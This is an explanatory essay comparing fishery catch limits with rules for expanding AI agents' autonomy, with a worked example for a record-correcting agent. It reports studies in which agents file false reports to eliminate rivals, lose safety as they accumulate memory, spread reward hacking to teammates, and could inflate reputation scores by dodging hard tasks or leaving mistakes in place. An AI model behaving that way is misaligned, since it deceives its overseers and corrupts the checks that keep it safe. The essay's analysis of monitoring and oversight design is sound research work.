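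Ye and Steinhardt mainly wanted to know whether agents could enforce rules on one another. The rules, adapted from an FAO code, required agents to fish sustainably and to favor conservation when unsure. Half the agents in each group were well behaved. The rest were either models fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code or models instructed to win at all costs. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules.

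When every report led to immediate removal, the agents told to win filed so many false reports that the simulation collapsed within three rounds. The fine-tuned agents mostly filed accurate reports in the fishery, perhaps because other agents' overfishing reduced their own future catch. In two other settings, where removing any competitor helped them, they filed many more false reports.

Ye and Steinhardt then gave each agent a reputation for accurate reporting:

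(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

where v is the number of its reports that a small language model has confirmed, f is the number it has rejected, and k sets the penalty. A new agent starts at 2/3. If k is 3, three false reports reduce this to 2/21, so later reports from that agent carry little weight.

The table shows how well each method removed rule-breakers in the fishery while sparing other agents. A score of 1 means the method did no better than removing agents at random.

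| Method | Against fine-tuned agents | Against agents told to win |
|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 3.14 | 0.81 |
| Check every report first | 3.76 | 1.24 |
| Reputation with growing penalties | 4.47 | 1.91 |

A simpler reputation rule, without growing penalties, scored 7.65 against the fine-tuned agents but only 1.25 against those told to win. Growing penalties are therefore safer when nobody knows what kind of misbehaviour to expect. However, these scores measure which agents were removed, not how many fish were left. They show that enforcement can work when agents do not know the exact limit, but not that the agents found it.

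### Harvest rules found by machine learning

A learning system can also act as the fishery manager. *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* trained a neural network to set the yearly harvest rate in a simulated Alberta fishery for walleye, a freshwater fish. In about one year in 40, the number of young fish was 10 to 30 times the usual. The network received a biomass estimate with a typical error of 10 per cent, and one version also received the average weight of the fish.

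Over 1,000 simulated years, the network that used only biomass scored 250 for total catch, compared with 229 for a standard Canadian hockey-stick rule and 237 for a constant harvest rate. But a hockey-stick rule tuned on the same simulation scored 253. Most of the network's advantage over the standard rule therefore came from being fitted to this fishery, and managers could fit a simpler rule without using a neural network.

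When only large fish counted, the network did much better, scoring 127 with average weight as an extra input, while the best alternative scored 96. It learned to leave a large generation of young fish alone for several years, then take up to three quarters of the stock in a short burst. Managers who tested only the usual rules would not have found this strategy.

Every run used the same level of error in the data, so the results do not show how performance changes as surveys get worse. But when the goal was a steady catch, the network that used average weight scored slightly below the constant harvest rate. It changed its harvest rate erratically, probably because it was reacting to errors in the weights.

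The tests also used the same model of the lake as the training, so they do not show what the network would do if natural deaths doubled or surveys became biased. Hidden changes of these kinds made harvest rules fail in the New England simulations. Training in simulation is a good way to design a rule for a well-understood fishery, but the network trained for six million simulated years and did not have to learn the limit while its mistakes could deplete a real fish population.

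### Agents that change as they work

Some language-model agents keep learning after release by storing records of past tasks or building tools for later use. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such agents stayed safe. One coding agent refused 99.4 per cent of harmful requests before it built up a memory of earlier work and 54.4 per cent afterwards. Agents that created and reused tools behaved unsafely in about two thirds of the tests designed to expose this problem.

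These agents became less safe without anyone attacking them. In one of the paper's examples, a customer-service agent learns from its records that refunds earn good ratings, and begins to offer refunds customers have not requested. The ratings are a misleading indicator, like the user ratings that helped make GPT-4o too flattering. Telling agents to treat their memories only as a reference restored some, but not all, of the lost safety.

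An agent can also learn to cheat from other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 per cent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. They went on to cheat in new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44 per cent for those with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent for the others.

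An agent that sees a cheat accepted learns that the enforced limit is looser than the written one, as a skipper does when another boat lands fish above its quota without a fine. But this can explain only part of the result, because seeing a cheat rejected did little to prevent cheating. Some agents may copy what they see. A developer who tests agents one at a time would miss the effect.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

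American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. Waymo knew this limit, but the software in its driverless taxis did not always recognise when it applied. In September 2025 one of the taxis drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. The federal road safety regulator opened an investigation the following month.

In Austin, Texas, school buses carry cameras that record illegal passing. The school district counted 19 violations by Waymo cars between the start of the school year and 20 November. At least five occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software to solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools while children were getting on and off buses, but the company declined.

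In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software correction that it said it had installed across the fleet by 17 November. The district also let Waymo collect data from its buses in December. Even so, the district had reported at least four more violations by mid-January 2026, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation that month. In one January case, according to the board, the car prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past.

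The car in that case did use its fallback, which failed because the person made a mistake. The outside cameras were valuable because they showed that the violations had continued after Waymo reported a fix. They served the same purpose as a research survey that does not depend on the fishing fleet.

A district police official compared Waymo unfavourably with human drivers, 98 per cent of whom do not get a second ticket after their first. This comparison is harsh on Waymo because it sets a whole fleet, controlled by one driving system, against individual drivers. If 200 cars each had a 2 per cent chance of reoffending, four further violations would be normal. But Waymo's further violations occurred within about two months, so the first correction still seems to have been incomplete. Nobody can say how much it helped without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it.

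### How far this evidence reaches

The fishery tests show that some models can stay within a limit they are able to calculate, but many fail to when the limit falls or other agents overfish. The tests are weaker evidence about limits agents must discover, because even in the lake with a hidden growth rate, agents see exact fish counts and get feedback after every round.

Language models may also have learned from their training data how to behave in a commons problem. Gupta and colleagues warn that tests with explicit payoffs can trigger remembered behaviour instead of reasoning. Hiding the payoffs reduces this problem, but a model could still recognise a shared fishery as a textbook example. A stricter test would use an unfamiliar resource, hide its growth rate, and report counts that contain errors and arrive several rounds late. It would also need many more than five runs per model, because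 a group that crosses the limit in one run out of ten would still have a 59 per cent chance of staying within it in all five.

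## What would a rule for an AI system look like?

Suppose an AI agent corrects a company's customer records and learns from the results. (This is an illustration with invented figures, not a tested design.) A few employees look for its mistakes and reverse them. They can keep up as long as the number of unreviewed corrections a day stays within some limit. Above it, mistakes build up faster than the employees can reverse them, much as a fish stock shrinks when the catch exceeds the surplus. Nobody knows the limit, but a trial suggests that it is about 1,000 corrections a day.

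### Where to start and how fast to expand

The company can set the starting allowance with the buffer formula from fisheries, m = exp(zσ). Suppose σ is 0.5, as it is for the best-studied stocks on the US west coast, and the company accepts a 1 per cent chance of starting above the true limit. The normal quantile z is then −2.326, so

m = exp(−2.326 × 0.5) = 0.31

The agent starts with about 310 unreviewed corrections a day and sends the rest to an employee.

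If all goes well, the company raises the allowance by a fixed percentage each day. The right percentage depends on the feedback delay, because the allowance keeps growing until somebody notices that it is too high. Suppose the company takes τ days to notice, and is willing to exceed the limit by a share v at most. The daily increase, g, must then satisfy

(1 + g)^τ = 1 + v

With a delay of five days and an accepted overshoot of 10 per cent, g is 1.9 per cent, and the allowance reaches the estimated limit after ln(1/m) ÷ ln(1 + g) = 61 days. The table shows how this changes with other assumptions. Its last column gives the difference, in full days' work, between raising the allowance slowly and setting it at 1,000 from the first day.

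| σ | Feedback delay | Accepted overshoot | Start (share of estimate) | Daily increase | Days to reach estimate | Days' work given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 days | 10% | 31% | 0.3% | 366 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 5 days | 10% | 31% | 1.9% | 61 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 1 day | 10% | 31% | 10% | 12 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 5 days | 10% | 56% | 1.9% | 31 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 5 days | 2% | 31% | 0.4% | 294 | 120 |

Getting feedback in one day instead of five reduces the work lost to caution by four fifths, without allowing a larger overshoot. Halving the error in the estimate reduces the lost work by about 70 per cent. A company that wants more work from its agent should therefore look at improving its audits and tests before it loosens the rule. With a 30-day delay, the climb takes a year, and most companies would probably abandon the rule long before then.

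The 1 per cent risk applies only to the starting allowance. The company's own figures give an 8 per cent chance that the true limit is below 500 and a 50 per cent chance that it is below 1,000. An agent that climbs to the estimate will therefore exceed the limit about half the time. Climbing slowly doesn't prevent this, but it keeps the excess small.

### When the agent crosses the limit

Suppose the true limit is 600. The agent passes it after about 34 days, and the company finds out five days later, when the allowance has reached 660. By then the agent has made about 150 more corrections than the employees could check. With one-day feedback and the faster climb, the allowance also peaks at 660, but the agent makes only about 30 corrections too many.

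If the company trims the allowance to 590, the employees can do only ten extra checks a day and need 15 days to clear the backlog, whereas they finish within a day if it halves the allowance to 330. The company also has to lower its estimate of the limit, or the agent will return to 600 in about a month and exceed it again.

An automatic cut works best when someone checks the alarm soon afterwards, because a deep cut loses a lot of work if the alarm is false. After an unnecessary halving, the allowance takes 36 days to recover at 1.9 per cent a day, and the system loses about ten days' work. If a reviewer checks the alarm within two days and restores the old allowance, the system loses only one day's work.

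### The other parts of the rule

The allowance and its pace need other parts around them.

| Part | In the example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent indicator | Auditors check a random sample of corrections | An agent that selects or reports its own results can look safer without being safer |
| Automatic cuts, faster than increases | The allowance halves when the audit finds a growing backlog | People under pressure tend to postpone cuts while the damage grows |
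| Fallback | The agent leaves the correction for an employee | It needs something harmless to do when the allowance runs out or the audit stops |
| Conditions for human review | Unfamiliar records, mass changes, missing audit data | The rule's designers did not test it on these cases |
| Separate approval | Someone not responsible for the agent's output approves a higher ceiling | People who gain from a higher limit can easily find reasons for one |

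Several recent proposals for AI agents include some of these parts. *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) scores an agent from records that the agent cannot alter. Operators may automate cuts to the agent's authority, but a person must approve every increase. The score drifts back towards a neutral value while the agent is idle, because old records are weak evidence of current behaviour. The proposal is one company's draft for an internet standards body, not an adopted standard, and it expired in November 2026.

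Sato's score rises when an agent rarely has to reverse its own decisions, which seems sensible if the agent isn't trying to raise the score. But an agent that learned from the score could do better by leaving a mistake in place than by undoing it. The company in the example would therefore want the auditors to count every mistake, whether or not the agent had reversed it.

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) borrows the error budget from the engineers who run large websites. The operator decides how many mistakes to tolerate in a period, and the agent's autonomy grows or shrinks with how much of that budget remains. For example, if the company tolerates mistakes in 1 per cent of 10,000 monthly corrections, the budget is 100 mistakes, and an agent that has made 90 by the middle of the month loses some autonomy. An error budget is easier to explain than a buffer, but it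 treats unused budget as room for more autonomy, so it suits only mistakes that somebody can repair.

A cut must also apply to actions that are waiting to be carried out. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose approved order waits in a queue. If new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit in the meantime, the system rejects the order when it reaches the front. Shajari has tested this only in simulated trading, but it applies to the record-keeping agent too. If 200 corrections are waiting when the allowance halves, they should count against the new allowance.

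Shajari also does not assume that an agent keeps its permission after a learning update, since the evidence for that permission came from the earlier version. This is hard to combine with frequent updates. If feedback took five days to arrive, a company that released an update every five hours, as Cursor can, would release 24 versions before it got any feedback on the first. If each update reset the agent's allowance, the allowance would never rise above its starting level. The company would have to update the agent less often, or test each new version well enough to show that the old evidence still applies.

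### Where the comparison with fisheries may fail

An agent can use up a day's allowance of 310 corrections in a minute. No fleet can use up its allowance that fast, which is a reason for more caution with the agent. The company could add an hourly limit, so that someone sees the first results before the agent has used the whole day's allowance. Speed does little harm if feedback speeds up too. A program that detects bad corrections within a minute could stop the agent sooner than a fisheries officer could stop a boat. But if people do the checking, a faster agent makes more corrections before they finish.

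*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) shows the effect of delay in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. A circuit breaker stopped all the agents once their observed losses reached the owner's limit. Losses ended 3 per cent above the limit when the breaker received loss data immediately, but at 2.2 times the limit when the data arrived a twentieth of the simulated trading day late, because the agents had already made purchases that nobody could reverse.

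A learner may also shape the evidence about itself, which again calls for more caution. Fishing crews do this when they choose where to fish, but an agent can adjust its behaviour with every reward it receives. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 0.1 per cent of easy corrections and 5 per cent of hard ones. If a tenth of its corrections are hard, its overall error rate is 0.59 per cent. If it learns to pass most of the hard ones to employees, so that only one in a hundred of those it handles is hard, the rate falls to 0.15 per cent, although it is no better at either kind. Passing them on may be a good way to use the agent, but the lower rate is no reason to let it handle more hard corrections, so the auditors should report a separate error rate for each kind.

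Copies of an agent can fail together, so they call for more caution than a single agent. Suppose the company runs 100 copies in separate offices, each with its own staff and limit. If the errors in the estimates were independent, a 1 per cent risk would put about one office above its limit at the start. But copies of one model, with allowances from the same trial, are likely to share an error. In the extreme case, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 offices start above their limits, and none has staff to lend to the others.

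In the simulation by Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, each purchasing agent kept within its own cap of 50,000 dollars an order. When a price alert prompted all 50 agents to buy at once, their combined exposure averaged 2.4 times the 250,000 dollars that the owner was willing to risk. With 1,000 agents and the same overall limit, it was 48 times the limit. A shared account that charged each order against the overall limit before the purchase kept exposure to about half the limit, but let through only 14 per cent of the purchases prompted by the alert. The account also depends on good estimates of the loss from each purchase. If losses are more closely linked than those estimates assume, the agents can still exceed the limit.

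Having many copies can also make learning safer. The company could raise the allowance in five offices and wait for the results before raising it in the other 95. A fishery manager with one stock can't do this. Testing in a few offices first works only if each office has its own limit. If all the offices relied on one group of employees to repair mistakes, the first five could stay well within that group's capacity without showing what would happen once the allowance rose in the other 95.

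Testing and rollback are the clearest reasons to be less cautious with AI systems. The company can run the agent overnight on copies of old records and compare its corrections with known answers. If this halves σ, the agent can start at 56 per cent of the estimated limit instead of 31 per cent. The company can also restore yesterday's version of the agent, and perhaps yesterday's records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal from Google Cloud to group an agent's actions into bundles that operators can reverse as a unit.

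If reversing a bad day's work takes only a few minutes, an overshoot of 50 per cent may be acceptable. With five-day feedback, the allowance could then grow by 8.4 per cent a day and reach the estimate in about two weeks. However, a rollback affects only what the company controls. Restoring a customer's old address in the database doesn't bring back a letter that has already gone to the wrong house.

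### When nobody can repair the harm

The worked rule suits the customer records because most mistakes are repairable, and a crossing makes some extra work for the employees. It can also suit harm that heals slowly, if the company accepts a smaller overshoot. For instance, customers who have received several wrong bills may take months to trust the company again. Lowering the accepted overshoot from 10 per cent to 2 reduces the damage from a crossing, but the climb then takes 294 days instead of 61. One-day feedback shortens that 294-day climb to 59 days. Fast feedback is therefore most useful for harm that heals slowly but can be detected early.

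The rule is unsuitable for irreversible harm, because an agent that climbs to the estimate will cross the limit about half the time. Accepting a smaller risk at the start doesn't solve the problem. With a starting risk of one in a million, the agent would begin at 9 per cent of the estimate, but it would still have an even chance of crossing the limit by the time it reached the full estimate of 1,000.

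A long record without harm is not enough to show that a type of correction is safe, either. Suppose one type could reveal the address of a customer who is hiding from a violent relative. If the agent makes n such corrections without harm, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of harm from each one is below about 3/n. Showing that the chance is below one in a million would take about three million harmless corrections, or more than eight years at 1,000 a day. If the true chance were one in 100,000, the first harm would occur after about 100 days on average at that rate.

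The limit on such actions has to come from outside knowledge. The company could find out which fields contain protected addresses, study leaks at other companies, and test the agent on invented customers. Liaw and Plaut describe full prior knowledge of the safety constraint as perhaps the simplest assumption in safe exploration. A designer with that knowledge doesn't need dangerous trials to learn the constraint, but such knowledge is often unavailable in practice.

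Some designs enforce outside limits by withholding permission, whatever the agent's record. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) lets agents that manage cloud software read data freely, but requires approval for changes to live systems and forbids deletions there. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, still requires approval for every job an agent submits. Before relaxing this rule, its designers want evidence that a class of actions works reliably without human correction. That is a good policy for computing jobs, because someone can rerun a job that fails, but no number of successful corrections would justify letting the agent publish a protected address.

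Financial losses fall in between, because they can often be compensated even when they can't be reversed. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) sets a conservative price on each action and lets the agent proceed only if a reserve can cover it. Otherwise the system chooses a safer action or refers the case to someone else. This limits total losses before any occur. But the price also has to come from outside knowledge, and no reserve can compensate for a death.

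### A fixed rule or informed judgement?

The strongest objection to a fixed rule is that an informed person may make better decisions than the rule does. An experienced employee can see that a sudden rise in mistakes came from one file of bad data, while the rule would halve the agent's allowance anyway. People also notice problems that no indicator measures. Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o, but a rule based on the automated tests would have allowed its release.

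On the other hand, people don't always use good judgement when it matters. Canada set the 1989 northern cod quota at nearly twice the catch that its own target implied. Reviewers of AI agents face less political pressure, but they make far more decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97 per cent of the actions the agent asked about. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission prompts turned off.

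Anthropic tested how carefully people read these prompts by having 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6 per cent of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands and did no worse in long sessions. In August 2026, Anthropic began making this check the default in place of manual approval.

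The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The automated check is a trained classifier that looks at the context of each command. The study still shows that asking a person to approve every small action is a poor safeguard, but for these reasons it doesn't show that fixed rules are better than judgement.

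People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic's users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. Some of those rejections were probably matters of taste, and the figures don't measure how many bad plans the users caught. Still, they support keeping human review for a small number of important cases. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats human attention, like money and risk, as a budget that every task draws on. If 2 per cent of the record-keeping agent's 1,000 daily corrections met the conditions for review, an employee would see 20 a day. At 20 per cent, the employee would see 200 and might soon approve them by habit.

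Singapore's guidance for AI agents, which Bengio and colleagues summarise, suggests human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and boundaries that the user has set. Anthropic combines its classifier with a fixed rule for unusual behaviour. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for manual approval. A person who sees a prompt after several blocks has a good reason to read it carefully, but the study did not test whether people do. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review the agent's high-stakes changes to live systems.

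A rule can also give people more freedom to lower a limit than to raise it. In the example, any auditor could halve the agent's allowance because something seemed wrong, but only the separate approver could raise the ceiling. A rule like this would have let OpenAI's testers stop the release without proving their case first. False alarms do little harm if someone checks each suspicion quickly, since halving the allowance by mistake for two days loses one day's work. If auditors raised false alarms every week, the company would have to ask them for more evidence, at least where mistakes are easy to repair.

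The company could test whether its experts would do better than the rule. Each week, the experts could write down the allowance they would choose, without seeing the rule's figure. Once the audits for that period were complete, the company could compare how much work the experts' allowances and the rule's would have permitted, and how often each would have exceeded what the employees could repair. If the experts did better for long enough, including in weeks when the company badly wanted more output, the company would have good reason to give them more control over the allowance.
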